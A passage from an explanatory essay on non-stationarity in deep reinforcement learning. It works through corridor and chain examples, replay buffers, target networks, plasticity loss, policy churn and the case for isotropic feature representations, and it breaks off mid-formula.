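# Non-stationarity in deep reinforcement learning and why it ties representation learning to control

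## How deep reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Deep reinforcement learning, or deep RL, uses a neural network to do this, which lets the program work from raw inputs such as the pixels of a video game. In supervised learning, a network trains on a fixed collection of examples with fixed answers. In deep RL, both the examples and the answers change as the program learns, because better play leads to new situations and better predictions give the network new answers to match. Researchers call this change non-stationarity, or drift. The network also forms its internal description of the inputs from this changing data. Researchers disagree about how much that matters, and about whether the network could learn the description separately from learning to act.

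### A corridor with two prizes

A corridor has seven squares, numbered 0 to 6. A player starts each game on square 2 and moves one square left or right per turn. The game ends when the player reaches square 0, which pays 1 coin, or square 6, which pays 5 coins. The other squares pay nothing.

The player is the *agent* and the corridor is its *environment*. The square on which the agent stands is the *state*, s. A step left or right is an *action*, a, and the coins are the *reward*, r. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of each action. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over the whole game, but each turn of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, walking straight left earns a reward of 1 on the second turn, which is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Walking straight right earns a reward of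 5 on the fourth turn, which is worth 0.9³ × 5, or about 3.65, so the best policy skips the near coin.

The *action value* Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Under the best policy, Q(5, right) is 5, Q(4, right) is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and so on back down the corridor. An agent with accurate action values for the best policy can act well by picking the action with the largest value in each state. *Q-learning*, the standard method for learning these values, uses the fact that the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action from the next state.

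A table of ten numbers describes the corridor completely, with one number for each of the two moves in each of the five squares. No such table is possible for a video game, where the state is a screen of pixels. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network and trained it on seven Atari games. Most later value-learning agents descend from their deep Q-network, or DQN.

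### A loss that stays put and a loss that moves

Suppose someone wants a network that tells cats from dogs. They collect N photographs x, write down the right answer y for each, and adjust the network's weights θ to make the average squared error small:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ( f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ )²

Here f(x; θ) is the network's output for photograph x. This setup is called *supervised learning*. Once the collection is complete, L is a fixed function of θ, and training tries to minimize it. The network's errors don't change which photographs are in the collection or the correct label for each one.

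An agent that learns action values minimises something that looks much the same:

L(θ) = average over (s, a, r, s′) in D of ( y − Q(s, a; θ) )²

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

Each *transition* (s, a, r, s′) consists of a state, the action taken there, the reward, and the next state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and θ⁻ is an earlier version of the weights. The *target* y is the value that the prediction should match. When s′ ends the game, the target is just r. Building a target partly from the agent's own estimates is called *bootstrapping*.

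The reward r and the next state s′ come from the game, and γ is a constant that the designer picks. The prediction Q(s, a; θ) depends on the weights, just as f(x; θ) did. Two other parts depend on the learner in ways that have no counterpart in the cat example. The data D consist of transitions that the agent collected, so they depend on its policy, which depends on the weights. The term max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) is the network's own output. Mnih and colleagues noted that supervised targets are fixed before learning begins, while theirs depend on the weights, so they wrote the objective as a sequence of loss functions with a new one at each iteration. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) calls the two effects input data non-stationarity and target non-stationarity.

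In the corridor, the agent's data might drift as its policy changes. Early on, the agent finds the near coin and its policy becomes "go left". It still explores with occasional random steps, but nearly all its transitions start on squares 2 and 1. Eventually a run of random steps takes it to square 6. After the value estimates have adjusted, the policy becomes "go right", and the transitions start on squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. Square 1, which used to supply half the data, now supplies almost none. Mnih and colleagues describe the same left-to-right switch and warn that the feedback loop between policy and data can leave the weights stuck in a poor solution or make them diverge.

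The switch also changes the correct predictions. From square 3, a policy that walks left earns 0.81 and a policy that walks right earns 4.05. A network trained to predict the current policy's returns therefore has a new target for square 3, even if it never bootstraps.

To see the effect of bootstrapping alone, hold the data still. Let D contain all ten possible moves, once each, and let every value estimate start at zero. Fit the estimates to their targets, recompute the targets from the fitted estimates, and fit again. This procedure, value learning as a series of regressions, is *fitted Q-iteration*. The targets develop as follows:

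| Round | (5, right) | (4, right) | (3, right) | (2, right) | (2, left) | Better move from square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | left |
| 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.05 | 0 | 0.9 | left |
| 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.05 | 3.65 | 0.9 | right |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.05 | 3.65 | 0.9 | right |
| 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.05 | 3.65 | 2.95 | right |

The step from square 4 to square 5 is the same in every round, with a reward of zero. Its target is 0 in round 1 but 4.5 from round 2 on, because the estimate for square 5 has improved. Information about the large prize travels back one square per round. In round 4 it reaches the starting square and the preferred move switches, so in a live game the change in targets would now change the data as well.

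With a table of ten numbers, this process ends after six rounds. Learning is harder with a neural network because its estimates share weights. Correcting the estimate for square 4 usually also shifts the estimate for square 5, which in turn changes the target for square 4. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this loop as a source of oscillation and divergence. In a large game, the policy also keeps reaching new screens, so the list of moves is never complete. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares each round to a new optimisation task, except that the network starts from the weights that solved the previous task rather than from random weights.

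All of this can happen without any change to the game's prizes or rules. If someone moved the large prize to square 0 after a thousand games, the *environment* itself would be non-stationary, which is a problem studied in continual reinforcement learning. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines such a case and finds that DQN and Rainbow, a well-known extension of it, perform poorly, with only a tiny fraction of the network's units still producing any output. But Klein, Luther and colleagues point out in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that even in a stationary environment, policy updates and better value estimates shift the inputs and targets, and networks can lose much of their ability to learn.

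### Features and readout

Researchers commonly divide an agent's network into two parts. All the layers except the last map the input to a vector called the *representation*, whose coordinates are the *features*. The last layer, the *readout*, turns the features into value estimates or action probabilities, usually by a weighted sum. In the original DQN, the input is four successive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, the representation has 256 features, and the readout has one output per available action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. As a small example, suppose a network gives square 4 the features (1, 2), and the readout weights for "right" are (0.5, 2). The estimate of Q(4, right) is then 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 4.5.

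In standard deep reinforcement learning, nobody specifies what features the network should learn. The only error signal is the gap between prediction and target, or its equivalent for a policy, and this signal passes back through the readout into the earlier layers. In *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) describe this as learning control (how to act) and representations at the same time, under supervision that is indirect, noisy and non-stationary. Changes in the data and the targets can therefore also change the features.

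### Replay buffers and target networks

DQN-style agents have two standard devices against drift, and each slows it down without ending it.

A *replay buffer* is a store of past transitions from which the agent draws its training batches at random. Mnih and colleagues adopted it partly because successive frames of a game are too similar to make good training batches, and partly because it averages the data over many past policies. Wu and colleagues show that if a buffer keeps everything, then after k + 1 games the distribution of stored data is k/(k+1) parts the old distribution and 1/(k+1) parts the newest game. In the corridor game, if the agent walks left for 99 games, all 99 stored second moves start on square 1. If it walks right in the hundredth game, the buffer gains a second move that starts on square 3, which is one per cent of the stored second moves. If the agent keeps walking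 right, that share reaches half by game 198. The buffer makes the change in the data gradual, but the data still shifts towards what the new policy produces. Real buffers are also finite. The 2013 DQN trained on ten million frames and kept only the most recent million, so its early games had left the buffer long before training ended.

Wu and colleagues argue that this smoothing slows learning late in training. They split the gradient at the start of each round (the direction and size of the first weight change) into a part due to new data and a part due to changed targets. The part due to new data has a factor of 1/k, so it shrinks as the buffer grows. To counter this, they sample recent transitions more often, which restores some of the data drift.

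A *target network* is a delayed copy of the value network, used only to compute targets. Its weights are the θ⁻ in the formula above. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer, 2026) credits the idea to a 2015 version of DQN and describes target networks as still the de facto standard in value-based RL, despite several proposals for doing without them. A hard update refreshes the copy by overwriting it with the current weights at fixed intervals. In the corridor, the target for the step from 4 to 5 might then stay at 0 for a thousand updates and jump to 4.5 at the next refresh. A soft update moves the copy a small fraction τ of the way towards the current weights at every step. With τ = 0.01, it closes half of any given gap in about 69 steps.

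Updating the target network slowly keeps the targets stable but leaves them stale, while updating it quickly keeps them fresh but risks bringing back the feedback loop. Pleiss and colleagues measured the drift between updates by training DQN on four small Atari-like games and taking snapshots of the weights between hard updates. In 97.8 per cent of the snapshots, the current network was already closer to the next target network than the existing target network was. The drift therefore continues while the target network is frozen, and the targets change only when it is updated. Bista (2026) titles the section on target networks in *Reinforcement Learning* "slowing down the moving target". *Learning to Play* notes that the fundamental reasons for instability remain despite both devices, since the agent still generates its own states by acting.

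### Which drift remains in which kind of training

Online value-learning methods such as DQN still have both kinds of non-stationarity. The training data come from the agent's own actions, so they change as its policy changes, and the targets change as its value estimates change, both after a delay.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The most common is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), whose network outputs action probabilities. The agent plays for a while with its current policy, then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, with a limit on how far one round of updates should shift the probabilities. It then discards the batch and plays again. This training is called *on-policy* because the data always come from the current policy or one very close to it. No buffer mixes in older data, so data drift is undiluted. Soon after the corridor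 agent switches to walking right, for example, its batches contain almost no data from square 1. Target drift is milder. Judging whether an action turned out better than expected requires a value estimate, and the targets for that estimate shift as the policy improves and, to the extent that they bootstrap, as the estimate itself changes.

Saheb Pasand and colleagues suggest that PPO's fresher data can reduce distribution shift compared with value learning. This is right if distribution shift means a mismatch between the training data and the current policy. But the drift discussed here is the change in the data from one batch to the next, which is probably more severe in on-policy training.

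In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of earlier play and does not act during training. This removes data drift, but the targets still move. The corridor example was an offline calculation. It used the same ten stored moves in all six rounds, but the targets kept changing until round 6. The offline setting is therefore useful for separating the two kinds of drift. Sokar and colleagues, for example, trained agents on a fixed dataset, once with the usual moving targets and once with fixed random ones.

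### Rank, dormancy and plasticity

Research on drift often uses three measurements, two of the network's state and one of what it can still learn.

*Effective rank* is the number of directions that account for nearly all the variation in the features. Suppose a network has four features, and the variation is split across four perpendicular directions as 70, 29.5, 0.4 and 0.1 per cent. If "nearly all" means 99 per cent, the effective rank is 2, since the first two directions account for 99.5 per cent. (Papers differ in the exact formula.) A low effective rank limits the values the readout can produce. For example, if a network gives squares 3, 4 and 5 the features (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), these all lie on one line, so the effective rank is 1. A linear readout can then only produce values that rise or fall in equal steps from square to square, so no choice of weights can produce the round-2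 targets for moving right, which are 0, 4.5 and 5.

A *dormant neuron* is a unit whose activation is close to zero on almost all inputs, relative to its layer. Sokar and colleagues score each unit by dividing its average absolute activation by the average over the layer, and call the unit dormant if the score is at or below a threshold. If a layer has four units with average activations of 2.0, 1.5, 0.49 and 0.01, the layer's average is 1.0, so each unit's score equals its average activation. At a threshold of 0.1, which they use in most of their performance tests, only the last unit is dormant. A layer can have low rank without having dormant units. In the example with features on one line, both units are active and the rank is still 1.

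*Plasticity* is a network's ability to fit new targets from its current weights, compared with a fresh network. Klein and colleagues define the loss of plasticity as the existing network's error after training on a new task, minus the error of a randomly initialised network trained on the same task with the same optimiser. If the old network ends at an error of 0.25 and the fresh one at 0.10, the loss of plasticity is 0.15. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023), researchers trained an agent for 200 million frames, saved its policy every 10 million, and then trained a network to evaluate the saved policies one after another. Although the tasks were related, the network took longer and longer to bring its error down, unless the researchers reset its weights before each task.

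Plasticity cannot be reliably inferred from the other two measurements. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, found that networks often lose plasticity without any saturated units (units stuck at a constant output). A high count of active units therefore does not guarantee that the network can still learn.

### The question in dispute

Drift is inherent to deep RL, and researchers disagree about how features should be learned under it. Saheb Pasand and colleagues argue that representation learning and control are inseparable in deep RL, that non-stationarity is a structural property of it, and that training should therefore deliberately shape the features for a changing objective. On a rival view, the problem is the network's trainability. As long as the network can fit new targets about as well as a newly initialized one, drift does no harm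 and the features need no deliberate shaping. Others propose learning the features separately, from a signal other than the value or policy loss. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes this decoupling as a focus of recent research and an effective way to handle complex observations.

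## How changing data and changing targets move the features

Drift reaches the features through the gradient of the loss. Let φ(s) be the feature vector of state s, w the readout weights for the chosen action, and y the target. With a linear readout, the loss on one transition is

ℓ = ½ (w·φ(s) − y)²

When the agent differentiates this loss, it treats y as a constant, although y usually contains the agent's own estimates. The gradient with respect to the features is then

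∂ℓ/∂φ(s) = (w·φ(s) − y) w

The part in brackets is the current error, a single number, and w is the vector of readout weights. A gradient step therefore moves the features along w in proportion to the error, in the direction of w if the estimate is too low and in the opposite direction if it is too high.

In the earlier example, square 4 has features (1, 2), readout weights (0.5, 2) and an estimate of 4.5. If the target is 3.5, the error is 1 and the gradient with respect to the features is (0.5, 2). A step of size 0.1 moves the features to (0.95, 1.8), and the estimate falls to 4.075. The second feature moves four times as far as the first because its readout weight is four times as large, whether or not it was the misleading one.

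The same calculation for the readout gives (w·φ(s) − y) φ(s), so the readout and the features each move along the other's direction. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, derive both rules for all states at once and point out that learning can stall in a game where rewards are rare. Predicting zero everywhere is nearly correct in such a game, and the agent can do that by shrinking w almost to zero. The features then hardly move, whatever states the agent visits.

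Lyle and Rowland's model ignores how often the agent visits each state. Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, include it. For an agent that evaluates one fixed policy, the features of state s change at the rate

η · d(s) · ( r(s) + γ · average of w·φ(s′) − w·φ(s) ) · w

Here η is the learning rate, d(s) is the share of the training data that starts in s, r(s) is the average reward there, and the average runs over the possible next states s′. Data drift appears in this formula as changes in d(s), and target drift appears as changes in w·φ(s′).

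### The feedback loop

In a neural network, φ(s) is the output of earlier layers whose weights serve every state. A step that moves the features of one state therefore usually moves the features of others. Together with the gradient rule, this gives a loop:

1. The agent acts, and its policy determines which states enter the training data.
2. The error on each sampled transition moves the features of that state along w, and moves w along the features.
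3. Because states share weights, the features of other states move too, including those of the next state s′.
4. The target for s contains γ w·φ(s′), so the target changes, and so does the next error.
5. In some states a different action now has the highest estimated value. The policy changes, the agent visits different states, and the loop returns to step 1.

Supervised learning has only steps 2 and 3, offline reinforcement learning adds step 4, and online deep RL has all five. Saheb Pasand and colleagues add that the distribution of feature vectors keeps changing, so the best readout weights change too. Their tracking theorem concerns how closely the readout can follow those weights.

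Moving targets alone are not enough to ruin the features. Tang and Munos studied a case with a fixed policy, a steady distribution of states and features that can be adjusted independently for each state. They proved that the value error never rises if the chain of states is *reversible*, meaning that in the long run the agent moves from any state x to any state y as often as from y to x. In that case, the features and readout together follow gradient descent on a single fixed measure of error, even though the targets keep moving. Few games are reversible; for example, the corridor agent that has learned to walk right never walks back. But Tang and Munos also simulated 100 random environments that very probably break the condition, and the error still tended to fall, though not at every moment. Their analysis leaves out the changing policy and the shared weights.

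### A chain of three states

A smaller example than the corridor shows what the features must represent when targets move. An agent passes through states 1, 2 and 3 in order, with no choice of action. Leaving state 3 ends the game and gives a reward of 1, and the other steps give no reward. The discount factor is 0.9, all estimates start at zero, and the agent uses fitted Q-iteration, as in the corridor.

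| Round | Target for state 1 | Target for state 2 | Target for state 3 | Gap between states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 |

The data are the same three transitions in every round. Suppose the network has a single feature and a readout weight of 1. In round 1, the features 0, 0 and 1 fit the targets perfectly, so no error pushes states 1 and 2 apart. In round 2, the target for state 2 is 0.9, while the target for state 1 is still 0. Because the two states have the same feature, every readout gives them the same value, and the best shared value, 0.45, is wrong by 0.45 for both. The features therefore have to change. With the readout weight still at 1, the error on state 2 is −0.9, which pushes its feature up, and the error on state 1 is zero. If the earlier layers respond almost identically to the two states, the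 push on state 2 also raises state 1's feature and creates an error there.

In round 3, state 1 has to move close to state 2 again. The network first had to treat states 1 and 2 alike, then group state 2 with state 3, and finally give all three similar values. A supervised network trained from the start on the targets 0.81, 0.9 and 1 would never have had to fit the large gap between states 1 and 2 that appeared in round 2.

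*The Value-Improvement Path* (2020) describes value-based RL as a sequence of value prediction problems instead of one stationary problem. It proposes learning a representation for the whole sequence, on the grounds that features that can represent past value functions will also suit future ones. Training a standard agent to also predict values along this path roughly doubled its mean and median scores on Atari games.

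The table assumes that the agent finishes each regression, which real agents don't do. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, analyse the opposite extreme, where the agent updates its targets after every gradient step. Their main example is a family of artificial games with H stages and an informative reward only at the last. Each stage has its own two-layer network, and the agent acts at random throughout training, so the data distribution stays fixed and only the targets change. As in the chain, the learning signal starts at the last stage and moves back one stage per update. In a ten-stage game, the first stage can't receive an informative target before update 10.

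Li and colleagues prove that earlier stages can begin learning useful features before later stages are accurate. The half-learned estimates at one stage already vary with the state in a useful way, so the stage before it can learn from them, and its targets improve as those estimates do. In these games, this signal comes entirely from the maximum in the target. A random policy earns the same average return whatever the agent does before the last stage, so a network that predicted the random policy's returns would predict the same value for every action in those earlier stages.

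To measure what moving the features contributes, they also compared one update of the whole network with one update of the readout alone, using the same starting weights and data. To leading order, the full update moves the prediction 2(d + 1) times as far as the readout update towards the part of the target that depends on the state, where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, the factor is 22. The result applies to a first update in a game built to suit the analysis, and using a separate network for each stage rules out the interference described for states 1 and 2. Even so, imperfect, moving targets produced good features in this case.

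### Whether new data lose their pull

The strength of the loop may also change over a long run. Wu and colleagues argue that it does in fitted Q-iteration, because a replay buffer that keeps everything dilutes new data. With μₖ for the distribution of the stored data after k episodes and dₖ₊₁ for the data from the next episode, the rule is

μₖ₊₁ = k/(k+1) · μₖ + 1/(k+1) · dₖ₊₁

Each round starts at the minimum of the previous loss, where the gradient on the old data with the old targets is zero. That leaves only the effects of new data and of changed targets:

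starting gradient = (1/k) · [gradient on the newest episode, with old targets] + [average over the buffer of 2 · (old target − new target) · ∇f]

Here ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. Wu and colleagues call the two parts distributional shift and target drift. Suppose the newest episode on its own would produce a gradient of size 5. It contributes 0.05 to the starting gradient after 100 episodes and 0.0005 after 10,000, so an equally surprising episode has a hundredth of the effect later in training.

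Wu and colleagues argue that such small gradients can trap training near *saddle points*, where the loss is almost flat although it still falls in some directions, and that this is one cause of plasticity loss. (The other cause they name is that weights left over from the previous round, unlike random ones, may not let the network adjust its outputs for different inputs independently.)

#### Sample Weight Decay

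Sample Weight Decay is their way of favouring recent transitions. A transition's weight starts at 1 and falls linearly with its age until it reaches a minimum:

weight = max( w_min, 1 − age/T )

The agent draws each transition with a probability proportional to its weight. In most of the experiments, T is 80,000 steps and w_min is 0.1, so a transition's weight reaches its floor after 72,000 steps. In a full buffer of a million transitions, uniform sampling draws 7.2 per cent of each batch from the newest 72,000, while weighted sampling draws about 30 per cent from them.

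Wu and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, three Atari games and four harder tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, using a different replay-based algorithm for each group. They report gains of 13.7 to 30.1 per cent in the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. The largest gain came on a humanoid running task when the agent made five updates per step of experience. In one comparison on that task, the average return was 190 with uniform sampling and 229 with the method, with standard deviations of 8 and 37 over five runs. The second spread is wide, but all 25 combinations of T and w_min they tried averaged between 202 and 242 over five runs each.

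In the reverse experiment, an agent that favoured old transitions had smaller gradients and scored worse than one that sampled uniformly, so recency matters on this task.

Whether it matters for the reason given in the theorem is less clear. Another result in the same paper bounds how far the agent falls short of optimal play by its errors on the states that the current and optimal policies visit. Errors on states that only old policies visited don't affect the bound. Recent transitions come from policies close to the current one, so favouring them should help even if the size of the gradient is irrelevant. The reverse experiment is consistent with both explanations.

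Recency alone does not easily explain the results with other decay schedules. Squaring the linear weight gave a return of 133, far below that of uniform sampling. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overly aggressive forgetting. But with the same T and w_min, the squared schedule would take about 23 per cent of each batch from the newest 72,000 transitions, more than uniform sampling but less than the linear schedule. If only recency mattered, its return should have fallen between theirs.

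#### The limits of the 1/k result

To get a clean 1/k decay in their theorem, Wu and colleagues remove target drift by setting the value after the end of the episode to zero. This is correct only for the last step of an episode, where the target is just the reward. At every earlier step, the target includes an estimate that can change, and the part of the gradient due to target drift has no factor of 1/k.

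In the three-state chain, only state 3 is a last step. Suppose the buffer holds 10,000 identical passes through the chain when the target for state 2 rises from 0 to 0.9. A third of the stored transitions now have an error of 0.9, the same share as if the buffer held one pass. A growing buffer therefore does not dilute target drift, though the drift may fade as the estimates settle.

The other qualification is that real buffers fill up. Once a buffer holds its maximum of N episodes, each new episode replaces the oldest one:

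μₖ₊₁ = μₖ + (1/N) · (dₖ₊₁ − d_oldest)

Once the replay buffer is full, the newest episode's share of the gradient is small but stays at 1/N however long training continues. In Wu and colleagues' Atari experiments, the buffer holds a million transitions and training lasts ten million steps, so the share stops shrinking after the first tenth of the run.

A small starting gradient is also partly expected. If one episode in 10,000 is new and the targets are unchanged, the loss has barely changed, and its minimum has usually barely moved. Supervised learning on a growing collection of photographs would show the same 1/k scaling. But in deep RL, the old data become less relevant as the policy changes, so the average over the buffer becomes a worse guide to what the agent needs to predict.

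### Policy churn

A trained network's *policy*, by contrast, can change very fast. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single gradient update changes the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value. They compared each network with its copy from one update earlier, on states from the replay buffer, across 15 Atari games. In Double DQN, a common variant of DQN, each update changed the greedy action in about 9 per cent of states, although it used only 32 transitions. In R2D2, a much larger agent with a recurrent network, each update changed it in about 6 per cent.

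Each update changes the greedy action in roughly 10 per cent of states, so over ten million updates the greedy action changes about a million times in the average state. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 deep RL practitioners how many updates it would take for the greedy action to change in a tenth of all states. The median guess was 1,000, but the measured number is about one. Most of this churn does not improve the policy. Late in training on Pong, where the agent's play was arguably already optimal, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5 per cent of states.

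Schaul and colleagues tested whether non-stationarity causes churn by training Double DQN normally for 50 million frames and then continuing under altered conditions. Churn stayed high when they fixed the data distribution, and it stayed at a similar level when they replaced bootstrapped targets with the returns that the agent had actually obtained. It fell sharply only when they froze the deep network's layers and trained just a linear function on top. Churn therefore doesn't need changing data or changing targets, but it does seem to need changing features. Schaul and colleagues suggest that it arises from noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state.

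A formula in Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, makes this more precise. After an update on a state s and action a, the estimate for another pair (s̄, ā) changes by approximately

η · [∇Q(s̄, ā) · ∇Q(s, a)] · error(s, a)

where error(s, a) is the target minus the estimate. The product in square brackets measures how far the two estimates depend on the same weights. If it is large, a correction in one place has side effects in the other. When the two best actions in a state have values of 2.00 and 1.99, a side effect of just over 0.01 is enough to switch them. Consistent with this, Schaul and colleagues found less churn with an algorithm that widens the gap between the best action and the rest.

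The policy change in step 5 of the feedback loop happens all the time, mostly as a side effect of updates on other states rather than because the agent has learned something about which action is better. Each change can send the agent to different states, so churn is a source of data drift even though churn doesn't depend on data drift.

Some of that drift is useful, because an agent whose preferences keep changing explores more. Schaul and colleagues found that Double DQN still learned well on many games after they removed its random exploratory actions. When they also made the agent act with its target network, which updates only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games. Acting with a separate copy of the network, refreshed about every 1,000 updates, kept most of the exploration benefit, so the agent needs far less drift than it has.

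Tang and Berseth focus on the harm caused by churn, the unintended changes in a network's outputs when it is updated. They argue that churn in the value estimates and churn in the policy reinforce each other, which they call the chain effect. Churn in the values alters the policy's updates, churn in the policy alters the value targets, and both bias the next update. Their method, CHAIN, draws a second batch at each update and penalizes differences between the current network's outputs on that batch and those of the network one update earlier.

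The penalty reduced churn and usually raised returns. The gains were large for PPO with networks four times the usual width, where the penalty raised the average return after ten million steps from 3,014 to 4,917 on a four-legged walking task and from 2,998 to 4,831 on a humanoid task. In two other algorithms that train separate value and policy networks, penalising policy churn often helped, but penalising value churn helped only slightly. Tang and Berseth suspect that the target networks in those algorithms already reduce value churn.

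In Tang and Berseth's offline experiments, penalising policy churn raised the score of an algorithm called IQL on five of six maze datasets. An offline agent collects no data, and IQL trains its value networks without using the policy, so policy churn cannot change the data or the value targets. Tang and Berseth acknowledge that IQL has churn without the chain effect. The gains must therefore have another source, which may also account for part of CHAIN's benefit in online training.

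## The view that features must be shaped for a moving objective

Most attempts to stabilize deep RL change how the agent updates its weights. Saheb Pasand and colleagues focus instead on the features, which they argue should follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution if the agent is to keep learning while its data and targets change. In such a distribution, the features vary equally in every direction, and their values along each direction form a bell curve, with few extremes.

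### The argument in steps

Their case runs as follows:

1. Because the data and the targets drift, the agent never trains its features against a fixed objective.
2. The drift is structural, so no optimiser can remove it.
3. How well a readout follows moving targets depends on how the features spread their variance over directions.
4. When only the value or policy loss shapes the features, most of their variance ends up in the few directions that recent targets favoured.
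5. Training should therefore control the spread of the features directly.

When Saheb Pasand and colleagues call representation learning and control inseparable, they mean steps 1 and 2. They argue that most earlier work steadies the optimiser or reduces noise in the updates, and so treats features as "passive byproducts of training". If step 4 is right, low rank and dormant neurons are predictable results of not shaping the features directly.

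The evidence for step 4 is a measure of how evenly the features' variance is spread across directions. The paper calls it the entropy of the eigenvalues, but its values only make sense as an effective number of directions, which is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction. (One reported value is 17.9, and a plain entropy that high would require tens of millions of directions.) In Atari experiments with PQN, a value-learning agent that needs no target network, the measure fell during training from 5.0 to 1.3 on Amidar and from 22.7 to 1.4 on Freeway. With PPO on Amidar, it fell from 21.0 to 3.5.

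### Why uneven features slow the readout

Step 3 rests on a theorem about the readout alone. With φ for the features, w for the readout weights and y for the target, as before, the average squared error is

L(w) = wᵀΣw − 2w·b + average of y²

Here Σ is the feature covariance, the average of φφᵀ, and b is the average of φy, which measures how the target varies with each feature. The gradient is 2Σw − 2b, so the best readout at any moment is

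w* = Σ⁻¹b

Gradient descent in very small steps changes the readout at the rate ẇ = −2Σw + 2b, where a dot means a rate of change. The tracking error is e = w − w*. Since b = Σw*, the readout moves at the rate −2Σe. Meanwhile w* also moves, at the rate Σ⁻¹ḃ if the covariance is constant. Subtracting one from the other gives

ė = −2Σe − Σ⁻¹ḃ

The contraction term, −2Σe, shrinks the error, and does so faster in directions where the features vary more. The drift term, −Σ⁻¹ḃ, is the movement of the best readout away from the current one. Saheb Pasand and colleagues state the theorem for the squared length of the error, Γ:

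Γ̇ = −4eᵀΣe − 2eᵀΣ⁻¹ḃ

The contraction term in this formula is always negative, but the drift term can have either sign, and the designer can't control which. The safest course is to strengthen contraction in its weakest direction, the one with the least variance. This favors isotropic features because, when the total variance is fixed, the smallest variance can't exceed the average, and it equals the average only when all directions have the same variance.

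Suppose there are two features with a total variance of 2. An isotropic network gives each a variance of 1, and an uneven network splits the total into 1.9 and 0.1. Let b change at a steady rate of 0.1 in the second direction only. The error settles where contraction and drift cancel. In a direction with variance v, that happens at

size of e = ḃ / (2v²)

This is 0.05 for the isotropic network and 5 for the uneven one, a hundredfold difference.

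The comparison exaggerates the gap because b contains the features. When a feature varies little, the same change in the targets produces a smaller ḃ. A fairer test makes the targets themselves drift equally, with the target changing at a rate of 0.1 for each standard deviation of the second feature. In the uneven network, that standard deviation is √0.1, or about 0.32, so ḃ is 0.032 and the readout error settles at 1.58. The relevant error for the agent is in its predictions, and it equals the readout error times the feature's standard deviation, or 0.5.

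| Comparison | Variance 1 | Variance 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout error, equal ḃ | 0.05 | 5 | 100 |
| Readout error, equal drift in the targets | 0.05 | 1.58 | 32 |
| Prediction error, equal drift in the targets | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |

A tenfold difference is still a serious handicap, but it depends on the direction of the drift. If the targets drifted along the direction with variance 1.9, the uneven network's prediction error would be 0.026, about half that of the isotropic network.

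### Insurance against unknown targets

Isotropy therefore protects against unfavourable target movements, and it is most useful when nobody can predict how the targets will move. Saheb Pasand and colleagues took the idea from self-supervised learning, where a network learns features from unlabelled images before anyone has chosen a task for them. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) proved two results about fitting a linear readout to such features. If the size of the readout's weights is penalised, any uneven set of features gives a larger systematic error on some task than an even set with the same total variance. Without the penalty, uneven features make the fitted weights noisier. The noise is proportional to the sum of 1/v over the directions, which is 2 for the isotropic network above and 10.5 for the uneven one.

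Saheb Pasand and colleagues treat deep RL as a sequence of such unknown tasks. But Das and Chaudhari (2026) object in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that the claim about systematic error holds only for the worst case over all tasks. They argue that natural tasks have structure that uneven features can exploit.

The objection has some force in deep RL, where the next targets usually resemble the current ones. *The Value-Improvement Path* similarly notes that the value functions an agent passes through are generally a much smaller set than all possible value functions. In the tracking model, if the designer knows how fast the targets drift in each direction, the total squared prediction error is smallest when the variance in each direction is proportional to the drift rate to the power 2/3. For example, if the targets drift eight times as fast in one direction as in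 the other, the best split of a total variance of 2 is 1.6 and 0.4, and the combined prediction error is about 30 per cent lower than with an even split.

Still, no one knows these rates in advance, and getting them wrong hurts learning. In the chain of three states, the first round of targets didn't require the network to tell states 1 and 2 apart, but the readout couldn't fit the second round without that distinction. This supports keeping some variance in every direction, though not necessarily equal amounts.

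### What the theorem leaves out

The assumption of a linear readout is mild, since most value networks end in one. Constant feature covariance is a much stronger assumption. Without it, the formula for Γ̇ has a third term:

2eᵀΣ⁻¹Σ̇Σ⁻¹b

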